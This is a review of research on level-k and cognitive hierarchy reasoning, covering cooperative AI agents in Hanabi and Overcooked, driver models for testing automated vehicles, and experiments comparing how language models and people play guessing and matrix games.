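| Level | Level-k, cross-play | Cognitive hierarchy, cross-play | Level-k, with Clone Bot | Cognitive hierarchy, with Clone Bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.55 | 4.33 | 3.70 | 4.21 |
| 2 | 15.67 | 15.79 | 9.95 | 9.26 |
| 3 | 20.67 | 19.51 | 13.38 | 13.10 |
| 4 | 21.05 | 20.57 | 14.09 | 13.59 |
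| 5 | 22.14 | 21.42 | 15.86 | 14.59 |

Cui and colleagues think the cognitive hierarchy did worse because even its top level trains mostly with low-level partners. According to their appendix, about 37% of level 5's partners came from level 1 and 37% from level 2. These partners make hints less reliable, so an agent has less reason to give hints. The researchers add that the resulting agent resembles level 3 of the level-k version, although it is closer to level 4 in both cross-play and games with Clone Bot.

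The appendix gives level 0 no share of the mixture. In Camerer and colleagues' model, level 0 would have a 14% share when τ is 2, the value Cui and colleagues say they used. Including level 0 would probably have made the results worse, because a partner that plays at random soon uses up the team's lives.

Knowing the true mix of levels helps a player in the cognitive hierarchy model because the player will face that population. But nobody had measured the levels of the partners these agents would face, and none of the test partners played as badly as level 1. The final agent also trained with a mixture, but about three-quarters of its partners came from the top two levels. Its success suggests that mixing levels isn't harmful in itself.

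### A bot in place of people

Cui and colleagues present their results as a step towards cooperation between humans and AI, but no people took part. They trained Clone Bot on 208,974 games from the website Board Game Arena to predict the move a human player would make in each situation. It is a much better stand-in for people than another self-trained agent, but Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025) point out in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* that records of people playing with each other leave out many situations that come up with an AI partner. These records also don't show how people react when they lose trust in their partner. For example, a person may start to ignore a partner's hints after watching it waste two lives.

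The scores don't show that people reason by levels in Hanabi either. Clone Bot's scores kept rising up to level 5, though one might expect level 2 or 3 to suit it best if most people were at level 1 or 2, as in many experiments with simple games. This isn't evidence that people reason in five steps, or a test of the model's predictions about people, because levels here are a way of training agents. Higher levels may suit Clone Bot simply because they play better; a level-1 agent can hardly play Hanabi, averaging about 4 points with a copy of itself. Many of the people on the website had also presumably played before and picked up conventions from others, so their games weren't initial play.

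### Off-belief learning

In *Off-Belief Learning* (2021), Hu, Lerer and colleagues built a different hierarchy to address a weakness in the usual one. In the usual hierarchy, a level-1 player who best-responds to random play treats the partner's past moves as meaningless, which prevents private codes. But the player also expects the partner's future moves to be random, which makes cooperation pointless. In off-belief learning, a level-1 agent interprets past moves as if a random player had made them, but expects every player to follow the agent's own strategy from then on. A level-2 agent interprets past moves as if a level-1 agent had made them, and so on.

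A small game shows the difference. Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob tries to guess which. Alice can switch a light on or off without losing points, give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the pet, or end the game and gain 1 point. If the game continues, Bob can stop and gain 0.5 points, or guess and gain 10 if he is right or lose 10 if he is wrong. Agents trained by self-play use the light as a code. They gain 10 with the partner they trained with, but about half of the pairs that didn't train together use opposite codes and lose 10.

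A level-1 Alice in the usual hierarchy expects Bob to choose at random even after he sees the pet, so she takes the 1 point. An off-belief Alice expects him to use what he sees, so she removes the barrier, and the pair earns 10 − 5 = 5 whether or not they have trained together.

Hu and colleagues report that their cognitive hierarchy agents never removed the barrier at higher levels either, and used arbitrary codes instead. By the level-k definition, a level-2 Alice should remove the barrier, because a level-1 Bob guesses correctly once he can see the pet. The codes could plausibly arise, though, because a level-2 Bob expects Alice to end the game at once and so never learns how to respond to the light. A level-3 Alice can then turn whatever response he happens to have into a code.

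The off-belief level 1 agent averaged 20.92 points in self-play and 20.85 in cross-play, which shows how far a team can get without any conventions. It knew both the colour and the number of more than 60% of the cards it played. When paired with Clone Bot, levels 1 to 4 scored 13.56, 16.03, 16.54 and 16.76. Most of the gain came from moving from level 1, which takes hints literally, to level 2, which assumes that its partner gives hints for sensible reasons.

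Off-belief level 4's score of 16.76 with Clone Bot casts doubt on a later claim about level-k. Cui and colleagues call their final agent's 16.59 with this partner the best result so far, but they list off-belief level 4 at 16.00. The two papers probably used the same Clone Bot, because they give identical scores for Other-Play and sequential level-k with it. They also disagree about which of the sequential agent's scores, 14.80 or 12.36, belongs to Color Bot and which to Rank Bot. If 16.76 is correct, the two methods are about equally good with Clone Bot. The main advantage of Cui and colleagues' method is that it is simpler, because off-belief learning needs a second network to guess the hidden cards and a simulator that can restart the game from those guesses.

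### Hanabi with real people

In an early test of Other-Play with people, Hu and colleagues recruited 20 members of a board game club, who each played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a strong self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points and bombed out in 45% of games with the Other-Play agent, compared with 9.15 points and 85% of games with the self-play agent. These scores aren't comparable with those for Clone Bot, because teams in this test kept the points they had earned before bombing out.

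Siu and colleagues ran a much larger trial, in which each of 241 people played four games with one agent and four with another, and rated both on teamwork, trust and predictability. The eight agents included off-belief agents at levels 1, 2 and 4 and a version of Other-Play. People gave the off-belief agents some of the highest ratings and scored more points with them than with Other-Play.

Tests among AI agents would have suggested the opposite ranking. When Siu and colleagues paired each agent with a pool of agents produced by other methods, Other-Play averaged 16.4 points, compared with 12.5, 14.8 and 13.5 for off-belief levels 1, 2 and 4. People seemed to react strongly to obvious blunders. Players could press a button after any move they found questionable, and 43% of the presses that followed a played card were for a card already known to be unplayable. The team's score correlated only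 weakly with how people rated an agent (0.20, excluding the agent that moved at random).

This is the best evidence so far that a hierarchy starting from literal meaning produces good partners for people. But it concerns off-belief learning, and neither Siu and colleagues nor two other trials tested Cui and colleagues' agents. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) tested two agents built on records of human games. As partners for strangers, both outscored human experts with more than 500 hours of experience, although experts did better when paired with each other. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) had 94 people play with another person and with two bots, one that followed fixed rules and one that had learned by playing with the rule-based bot.

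Such trials are expensive and hard to repeat. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) therefore offer a public test in which developers' agents play with bots trained on a large set of human games. They released only 3,079 of the games, to encourage methods that need little human data, and keep the bots on their own server. This setup makes comparisons fairer, but the agents are still playing with bots that imitate people.

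### Overcooked and unfamiliar situations

Overcooked is the other common test of cooperation with strangers. Two cooks in a small kitchen fetch onions, cook soup and deliver it, and both can see everything. Micah Carroll and colleagues introduced this test in 2019 and trained agents alongside a model of human play (described in Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo, *Adaptive Human–AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement*, 2026). An agent trained this way resembles a level-1 player whose level 0 comes from data instead of an assumption. This method avoids the question of how many steps of reasoning people take, but it requires many recorded games, which are hard to collect.

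Agents trained by self-play often fail with strangers in Overcooked too, but mostly not because of incompatible conventions. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) collected situations that arose when separately trained agents played together, then let agents start their training games from those situations. Each agent still trained only with itself, so it had no chance to learn another agent's conventions.

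| Kitchen | Self-play, usual start | Cross-play, usual start | Self-play, varied starts | Cross-play, varied starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Varied starting points more than doubled the cross-play score in two kitchens and almost closed the gap in Forced Coordination. The gap was already very small in two other kitchens. Gessler and colleagues conclude that Overcooked mainly tests whether an agent has seen enough situations. That conclusion is a little too strong for Coordination Ring, where a gap of 71 points remained.

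They illustrate the point with a version of the pet game in which Alice presses one of many buttons. Each button lights one of two bulbs, depending on the pet, and the bulb's number is odd for one animal and even for the other. Bob can therefore identify the pet whichever button Alice presses, yet agents trained by self-play fail with strangers because they have seen only a few of the bulbs. An agent trained as a best response to a random Alice is a level-1 player, and it gets a perfect score with every partner because it saw every bulb in training.

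A hierarchy that starts from random play may thus help partly by exposing agents to more situations, as Cui and colleagues' figures on bombing out also suggest. But this exposure isn't enough when players have to communicate. Gessler and colleagues designed new kitchens in which only one cook can see the recipe. In one, self-play agents averaged 154 points with their own partner and −55 with strangers, because wrong deliveries lose points. Training from varied starting points raised the score with strangers only to −17, and Other-Play raised it to 4. Gessler and colleagues expect off-belief learning to do well in that kitchen, where a cook can give up points to reveal the recipe, but they didn't test it.

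Later work on Overcooked has tested agents with people, but not agents trained by levels. In *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, for example, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had 130 people rate AI partners. People preferred an agent trained with a growing collection of partners, with extra practice with the ones it worked with badly.

### Level-k drivers

Engineers have also used levels to simulate human drivers when testing automated vehicles. In *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Driver and Vehicle Interactions for Verification and Validation* (2016), a level-0 driver who sees an obstacle brakes hard without considering the car behind. A level-1 driver assumes that the driver behind is at level 0 and would also brake hard at the obstacle, perhaps too late to avoid a collision, so the level-1 driver changes lanes instead. Engineers can then train an automated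 vehicle in simulated traffic with drivers of several levels.

Researchers choose level 0 themselves, as in hide-and-seek, but often take the number of levels from other studies. *An Interaction-aware Evaluation Method for Highly Automated Vehicles* (2021) stops at level 2 because an economics experiment found that people usually reason no further. People's levels vary even between laboratory games, so that experiment is weak support for a claim about motorway traffic.

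Other researchers object that a few fixed levels are too rigid. *Act to Reason* (2021) notes that drivers adapt to each other, and trains a simulated driver to switch between levels as traffic changes. *Modeling Human Driver Interactions Using an Infinite Policy Space Through Gaussian Processes* (2022) accepts that level-k matches real driving reasonably well, but finds that it allows too few types of driver, so it adds levels between the whole numbers, such as 1.5. Both changes make the model more flexible, which makes it more important to check its predictions against real traffic.

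Such checks are rare for driver models in general, according to Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2021), in *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles*. They compared a model from an existing automated-vehicle controller with recordings of human driving, and it predicted the right manoeuvre only 40% of the time. That model had learned drivers' goals from their behaviour and didn't use levels, so the result isn't evidence about level-k. But level-k driver models need to pass the same test before anyone relies on them to judge whether a vehicle is safe.

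## Language models and people in guessing games

The agents in the last section learned by practising a single task. Language models such as ChatGPT learn by predicting the next word across enormous amounts of text. They can play a game without practice, from a description of the rules. Their answers resemble initial play, and researchers can work out which level an answer fits, just as they do for people. Some researchers hope to use models as cheap substitutes for people in experiments, which works only if the models' choices are distributed like people's. Others want to know how people behave when a model is their opponent or adviser.

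### Replaying the classic experiments

In *Strategizing with AI*, Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) replayed 16 guessing games from five earlier studies with five language models: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, and OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini. Each model received the rules and a description of its opponents, then gave a whole number from 0 to 100 and its reasons. It played each game 50 times, starting afresh each time.

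The table covers the four 18-player games for which the original studies reported people's average guess. The target is the multiplier times that average.

| Opponents and multiplier | People's average | Target | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, 1/2 | 27.1 | 13.5 | 12.7 | 20.4 | 19.6 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| Students, 2/3 | 36.7 | 24.5 | 16.2 | 22.0 | 22.2 | 14.9 | 2.8 |
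| First-year economics students, 2/3 | 29.3 | 19.5 | 20.6 | 26.1 | 23.7 | 23.3 | 15.9 |
| Game theory conference audience, 2/3 | 19.0 | 12.7 | 15.3 | 20.5 | 21.6 | 7.4 | 0.7 |

The models guessed lower than people in 18 of the 20 comparisons. Alekseenko and colleagues conclude that models treat their competitors as more sophisticated than human players do. HSE University's press release *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists* adds that the models often play "too smart" and lose.

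The table supports this only for some of the models. Players aim for the target rather than the average, so a guess below the average isn't necessarily too low. Llama's average guess was below the target in all four games and Gemini's in three. But GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini each guessed too high in three of the four. Claude Sonnet 4 was within three points of the target in three.

All five models guessed lower when the description suggested cleverer opponents. With a multiplier of 1/2, GPT-4o averaged 9.4 against people with high scores on a test of puzzles with tempting wrong answers, and 22.8 against people with low scores. Gemini averaged 0.1 and 16.6 against the same two groups. All five models also guessed higher against angry opponents than against calm ones, and the original experiment had found that anger makes people play worse.

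However, the instructions also told each model that it belonged to the same group as its opponents and had the same skills, knowledge and intelligence. A model facing a conference audience was therefore also playing a member of that audience. It could have guessed lower because of what it assumed about the others or because it was imitating how such a person would play, so the experiment can't separate a model's ability from its beliefs about its opponents.

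The wording of the instructions also affected the models' choices. When Alekseenko and colleagues rewrote the instructions with synonyms, GPT-4o mini's average in Nagel's game with a multiplier of 2/3 rose from 22.2 to 33.5, moving it from level 2 to level 1. When they presented the game as a television contest in which players put stones in a pot, Llama chose 0 every time in ten of the 16 games. They point out that the models mostly kept their order, with Llama usually lowest, but it is hard to regard a level as a property of the model when a few synonyms can change it.

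Two of the games had only two players, so 0 was the best choice whatever the opponent did. None of the 500 explanations for these games included that argument. Llama's average choice against a conference audience was 0.9, so it evidently chose 0 almost every time, but its explanations relied on other reasons.

### Why an earlier study found lower levels

Lu (2024), in *Strategic Interactions between Large Language Models-based Agents in Beauty Contests*, had instead concluded that models reason less deeply than people, at levels between 0 and 1. Lu analysed 150 games among nine older models, with a multiplier of 2/3 and an upper limit that varied randomly up to 1,000. Scaled to a range of 0 to 100, the average guess was 38.9 for GPT-3.5, 41.1 for GPT-4 and 41.6 for Claude 2. Claude 1, PaLM, Baichuan 2, ChatGLM3 and Llama 2 averaged between 48 and 60, and ChatGLM2 gave no usable answers. *Game-theory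 behaviour of large language models* (2025), the journal version, reports the same range of levels.

Most of the difference is probably due to newer models. Between the two studies, the average guess fell from 41.6 for Claude 2 to 16.2 for Claude Sonnet 4, from 41.1 for GPT-4 to 22.0 for GPT-4o, and from 59.5 for Llama 2 to 2.8 for Llama 4 Maverick. The comparison is imperfect because Lu's models played each other and faced a changing upper limit. But Alekseenko and colleagues also compared Llama models of five sizes using the same instructions. In Nagel's game, the average guess was 53.0 for the smallest, with 1 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and 17.7 for the largest, with 405 billion. The three in between averaged 38.7, 42.5 and 34.1.

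The levels also depend on where the reasoning is assumed to start. GPT-4's most common guess, about 44.4, is less than one step from 50 but exactly two steps from 100. Lu's average levels are between 1 and 2.5 when measured from the upper limit instead of the midpoint. A start at 100 fits GPT-4's guesses better than a start at 50, although Nagel's data ruled out 100 as the starting point for students.

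*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) compared six Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Larger models mostly guessed lower numbers, but two of the six broke the pattern. The largest almost always answered 44.4. The model with 3 billion parameters averaged 0.9 when Teo stored each parameter in four bits, 44.5 with eight bits and 39.2 with sixteen. A setting unrelated to the game thus moved its guesses from near equilibrium to near level 0.

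Teo reports that the order of the other four sizes is statistically significant (p = 0.042). But that figure is the 1-in-24 chance that four numbers fall in the predicted order by luck, and Teo had already left out the two sizes that didn't fit. The evidence that size lowers guesses in Qwen models is therefore weaker than it looks.

Teo found that each language model's guesses clustered at one or two numbers, whereas Nagel's students were spread over several levels. Making a model's answers more random widened its clusters but did not add clusters at other levels. Pooling models with different sizes and settings raised the relative spread of choices from 0.109 to 0.179, close to the human figure of 0.200. Both the level-k and the cognitive hierarchy model explain group behaviour by a mixture of types, and many copies of one language model supply only one type.

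### Fitted levels in matrix games

In *CHBench*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2025) fitted both models to the choices of six language models in 15 matrix games. They paired the language models with each other and collected 30 choices from each player in every game. In one variant, players first discussed the game with an adviser, a copy of the same language model. In another, they saw a record of earlier rounds.

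The table shows the average fitted level. The last two columns use the cognitive hierarchy.

| Language model | Level-k | Cognitive hierarchy | After talking to an adviser | With a full record of earlier rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 1.05 | 1.14 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.05 | 1.22 | 0.46 | 1.31 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.05 | 1.15 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.13 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 1.07 |
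| Qwen-max | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.20 | 1.23 |
| GPT-4o | 1.10 | 1.25 | 0.69 | 1.32 |

These levels are similar to the values of τ that Wright and Leyton-Brown estimated for people. The models' ranking depends on which theory one fits. Llama 3.1 has the highest level under level-k but is a distant third under the cognitive hierarchy model.

Liu and colleagues conclude that talking to an adviser harms strategic reasoning and that memory improves it. Advice lowered the level of five models but raised DeepSeek's. The effect of memory is consistent, but it may not come from deeper reasoning. A player who has seen the opponent choose the same action several times can respond to it without considering what the opponent thinks, as players in the later weeks of the Swedish lottery could.

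Liu and colleagues also report that each model's level hardly changed between opponents in the same game. Levels vary more between different kinds of game. GPT-4o's guesses against Nagel's students correspond to level 2, but its average level in the matrix games is only a little above 1. In the 11–20 game, it looks like a nearly pure level-1 player.

### Predicting people in 1,500 new games

In *General Social Agents*, Manning and Horton (2026) had GPT-4o play the 11–20 game 1,000 times. It chose 19 in 87% of the games, compared with 12% of Arad and Rubinstein's students.

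To predict people's choices better, Manning and Horton gave GPT-4o added instructions based on level-k theory, such as to vary between levels 1, 2 and 3 or to pick low numbers at random. They looked for the mixture of instructions that best reproduced the 108 students' choices. The best mixture gave 47% weight to varying between levels 1 and 3, 34% to varying between levels 0 and 5, and 11% to random low numbers. This mixture also predicted choices in the cycle and costless versions much better than GPT-4o did without the added instructions.

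Instructions with no basis in theory didn't work. Manning and Horton had GPT-4o play as various historical figures, but the best mixture, which was 89% Julius Caesar, barely improved the fit. A mixture of instructions to always choose a particular number fitted the original data perfectly but failed on the other versions.

Manning and Horton then defined a family of 883,320 games by varying the range of numbers, the size of the bonus and the rule for winning it. In some games, both players win the bonus if they choose different numbers, and in others, they win it if the sum of their numbers is even. They drew 1,500 games at random and recruited people online to play them. The final sample was 4,249 people, about three per game. As one benchmark, they used the cognitive hierarchy model with τ = 1.5, because that was the value available for games without data.

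The table shows how many times more probability the instructed GPT-4o gave to people's actual choices, on average, than each alternative did.

| Alternative | Ratio |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o without instructions | 1.54 |
| Cognitive hierarchy, τ = 1.5 | 1.48 |
| Nash equilibrium | 1.38 |
| Every number equally likely | 1.22 |

The last row matters most for the cognitive hierarchy. Dividing 1.48 by 1.22 gives 1.21, so treating every number as equally likely gave people's choices about 21% more probability than the hierarchy did. Equilibrium also predicted choices better than the hierarchy, though Manning and Horton mixed 20% random choice into equilibrium. They didn't add random choice to the hierarchy, which already has 22% of players at level 0.

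This is strong evidence against using τ = 1.5 for any new game, but weaker evidence against the hierarchy in general. Only one participant in a hundred received a bonus based on the game, so many may have answered carelessly, and the original model allows for mistakes only at level 0. Wright and Leyton-Brown's version, with a lower τ and quantal response, would probably have done better. Manning and Horton didn't test it, and they added the comparison with the hierarchy after registering their plan for the study.

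The shares of players at each level, taken from human data, didn't carry over well to new games either. In a separate experiment, 955 people played four new games, including a version of the 11–20 game that ran from 1 to 10, with a bonus of 10 points. The most common choice in that version was 8, two steps below the top, whereas Arad and Rubinstein's students had most often chosen 17, three steps below the top. A fixed population of level-k players would have taken the same number of steps in both versions. In two of the four new games, the instructed GPT-4o predicted people's choices better than the students' choices did.

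### Games that models can't have memorised

A model may have seen the two-thirds game and its usual answers many times in training, in which case it can reply with 22 or 0 without working anything out. Liu and colleagues argue that this isn't a problem for their classic games, such as the prisoner's dilemma, because each name covers many games with different payoffs. However, other researchers have found that models keep playing the familiar strategy when the payoffs are changed so that it is wrong.

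Zhang and Sarkar describe that finding in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* and respond by designing unfamiliar games. They also require every level, up to some maximum, to choose a different action. Their most original game puts five players in a ring. Each chooses a number from 1 to 20 and receives that many points, plus 10 for choosing exactly 3 less than the neighbour on the left and 3 for choosing exactly 7 more than the neighbour on the right.

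Level 0 takes 20, the largest sure amount. Level 1 expects both neighbours to choose 20 and answers with 17, for 27 points. Level 2 chooses 14 and level 3 chooses 11. For level 4, undercutting again would mean choosing 8, for 18 points, but exceeding the neighbour on the right by 7 means choosing 18, for 21 points. The sequence therefore jumps back up. From level 0 to level 9, the choices are

20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16, 13,

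and level 10 would return to 20. A model that has noticed the pattern of subtracting 3 but doesn't check the payoffs goes wrong at level 4.

The other three games are adaptations of known ones. In the modified 11–20 game, players choose a number from 50 to 70 and get the largest bonus for undercutting their opponent by exactly two. In an auction, the losing bidder also pays. In a demand game, two players each claim part of a total of 20.

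Zhang and Sarkar tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen 3.6 27B, Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek v4 Pro against opponents at levels 0 to 9. In one condition, they told the model its opponent's level. In the other, the model had to infer the level from 30 of the opponent's past choices, which included some mistakes. The table gives the percentage of correct choices, first with the level stated and then with the level inferred from the histories with the fewest mistakes.

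| Model | Modified 11–20 | Auction | Demand game | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.0 / 81.0 | 54.0 / 14.0 | 49.0 / 2.0 | 41.1 / 61.1 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 91.0 / 90.5 | 92.5 / 10.0 | 83.5 / 1.0 | 86.0 / 64.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 88.5 / 90.0 | 87.5 / 14.0 | 88.0 / 2.5 | 71.1 / 65.6 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 89.5 / 80.5 | 91.0 / 18.0 | 86.5 / 0.5 | 86.7 / 55.0 |

When the opponent's level was known, three of the models usually made the correct choice, though Gemma 4 tended to fail when that choice required nine or ten steps. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was within one level of the right answer at least 91% of the time, but at deeper levels it regularly stopped one step short. Zhang and Sarkar read the models' written reasoning with the help of Claude Opus 4.8 and found that Sonnet got each best response right but took the wrong number of steps.

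Inferring the level was much harder in the auction and the demand game. Most wrong answers in the auction were only one level off, but in the demand game, counting answers one level off as correct still gives at most 6% correct. In the modified 11–20 game, Sonnet did much better than when it was given the level, and the other models did about as well. That game is the closest to a published one, so familiarity may have helped, but it also has the simplest pattern, with each level choosing exactly 2 less than the one before.

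Against a level-0 opponent, a single best response is enough, but the models often continued for several more steps, even after identifying the opponent correctly. In the modified 11–20 game, the right choice against a level-9 opponent is 50, the lowest number allowed, but the models returned to 70, the level-0 choice, in 64 of 80 trials.

Models were right more often when they wrote about what the opponent expected them to do. Sonnet's accuracy was 40% with this reasoning and 19% without it, and DeepSeek's was 21% with it and 10% without. The reasoning may not have caused the difference, because the models could have written it more often in the easier games.

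With more rounds of feedback, models can learn from past play better than people do. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026), leading models played rock-paper-scissors against programmed opponents for 300 rounds. They won more often than human players and beat more complex opponents. Recognising a pattern over 300 rounds is a different task from working out a level from 30 choices, and a player can exploit a pattern without understanding the reasoning behind it.

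Zhang and Sarkar's results distinguish how many steps of reasoning a model can carry out from how many it thinks suit its opponent. A single guess reflects both. These models can carry out far more steps than most people take, so a low level in some other game is unlikely to reflect a limit on their ability. They have difficulty deciding how many steps suit the opponent, and people playing against a model face the same problem.

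### What students expected of ChatGPT and Claude

In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025), 72 students played a three-player two-thirds game for a £3 prize. Each student played once against two other students and once against ChatGPT and Claude. The students didn't know what the models had chosen and got no feedback until the end of the session.

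| | Against students | Against the models |
|---|---|---|
| Average guess | 29 | 23 |
| Share choosing 0 | 4.2% | 15.3% |

Half of the students guessed lower against the models, by 18 points on average. Another 38% guessed higher, but by only 7 points.

Eleven students chose 0 against the models. Six said the models could reason their way to 0 or would know the game. Four expected the models to cooperate by choosing 0 so that everyone would share the prize, and one expected the models to cooperate at least with each other. Cooperation is an odd reason to choose 0 in a contest, since a three-way tie leaves each player with £1 and doesn't increase the total. The players could also share the prize by all choosing 25.

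Students who had solved the two-player version of the game chose 0 against the models more often than the other students did, but the difference was not significant at the 5% level (p = 0.066). The paper also reports the size of this group inconsistently, as 12 people in the main classification and 17 in the statistical test.

Some of the overall difference may come from practice, because everyone played against students before facing the models. In three of the four sessions, students had played other guessing games before the comparable game against people. In those sessions, the difference in average guesses was only 4 points and no longer significant, although choices of 0 still rose from 5.6% to 16.7%.

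### A wrong belief that cost nothing

The models were far less sophisticated than the students thought. Barak and Costa-Gomes had given the game to ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2 in February 2024, and both chose 50. ChatGPT described picking a number near the middle as a common strategy "known as the 'centipede game'", but the centipede game is a different game.

Against two guesses of 50, a student who chooses x faces a target of

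2/3 × (x + 50 + 50)/3 = (2x + 200)/9.

To hit the target exactly, x must equal this expression, so 7x = 200 and x is about 28.6. But the closest guess wins the prize, even if it isn't exact. A student who chooses 0 makes the target 22.2, which is 22.2 away from 0 and 27.8 away from 50, so the student wins the full £3. A student who chooses 49 makes the target 33.1 and also wins. The student wins with any guess below 50 and loses with any guess above it.

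Students therefore earned no less if they overestimated the models. A student who expected equilibrium play and chose 0 earned as much as one who predicted both guesses correctly and chose 28.6.

The same thing happens whenever the two opponents choose the same number. If both choose y and the student chooses a lower number x, the target is (2x + 4y)/9. The midpoint of x and y is (x + y)/2, which is higher than the target by (5x + y)/18, so the student is always closer. A student who was sure the two models would choose the same number could therefore choose 0 without any opinion about how deeply they reason. The students' explanations suggest that most had a more specific belief, but their choices alone don't show it.

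A year later, overestimating the models would have been less of a mistake. If both opponents had chosen 3, close to Llama 4 Maverick's average against Nagel's students, a student choosing 23 would have faced a target of 6.4 and lost. Some models choose 50 and others choose numbers near 0, so a player who knows only that an opponent is an "AI" doesn't know what to expect.

### Descriptions and advisers

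*Descriptions of artificial opponents shape human competitive behaviour* (2026) varies what people are told about an opponent independently of how it plays. Participants recruited online faced another person, an AI trained to imitate people or an AI trained to play optimally. Some knew which kind they faced, some knew only that it was "an AI", some heard that there was an even chance of two kinds, and some heard only that they had "an opponent". Because people given the same description can face different opponents, the researchers can tell whether participants are reacting to the description or to how the opponent plays.

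Researchers have also varied how they describe opponents to models. *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (2025) had models play the two-thirds game against opponents described either as humans or as other AI models, and reached the conclusion in its title. As with Alekseenko and colleagues' descriptions, this kind of test shows how a description affects a guess, but not whether the guess suits the real opponents.

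People also change how they play when their human rivals have help from AI. In *How do individuals interact with AI advisor in strategic reasoning?*, Di Cagno and Lin (2025) used ChatGPT to build an adviser based on level-k theory and offered it to some of the players in a four-stage guessing game. Those who competed against players with the adviser overestimated what the AI could do and responded by reasoning at higher levels themselves, which can lower people's guesses even if they never use the adviser. The adviser's effect on its users varied with their scores on a test of reflective thinking.

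If an adviser recommends the level-2 guess of 22 and everyone follows it, the target becomes about 15 and the advice is wrong. Good advice depends on how many players receive it and on how the others respond to knowing that number. An adviser for the guessing game needs an estimate of how the whole population will play, which the cognitive hierarchy model assumes players already have.

### Judging the other side's depth

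In the three-player contest, players lost nothing by badly misjudging the models, but in Zhang and Sarkar's ring game even a small misjudgement can lose a player several points. Suppose both neighbours are at level 3 and choose 11. The best response is 18, which earns 21 points. A player who thinks they are at level 2 expects them to choose 14, chooses 11 and earns 11 points. A player who thinks they are at level 4 expects them to choose 18, chooses 15 and earns 15 points. A player who ignores the neighbours and chooses 20 earns 20 points. Compared with ignoring the neighbours, judging their level correctly gains one point, and being wrong by one level in either direction loses at least five.

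Partners who want to coordinate have a similar problem. More reasoning doesn't help unless it matches what the other player does, as when a Hanabi agent reads more into a hint than its partner intended. A model and a person each have to estimate how many steps of reasoning the other will take, and each estimate changes the other's best choice. In the studies described here, people overestimated older models, while some newer models chose numbers that were too low for the people they were supposed to be facing.

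Telling a model its opponent's level removes the hardest part of the task, and a model would seldom have this information about a real partner. Past choices are a more realistic source of information, but Zhang and Sarkar's models used them well in only some games. Those models are the newest named in any of these studies, and none of them came out in late 2026. None of the studies had people and language models play a game in which both gain by coordinating, so the case for matching depths is based on contests and on games against simulated opponents.
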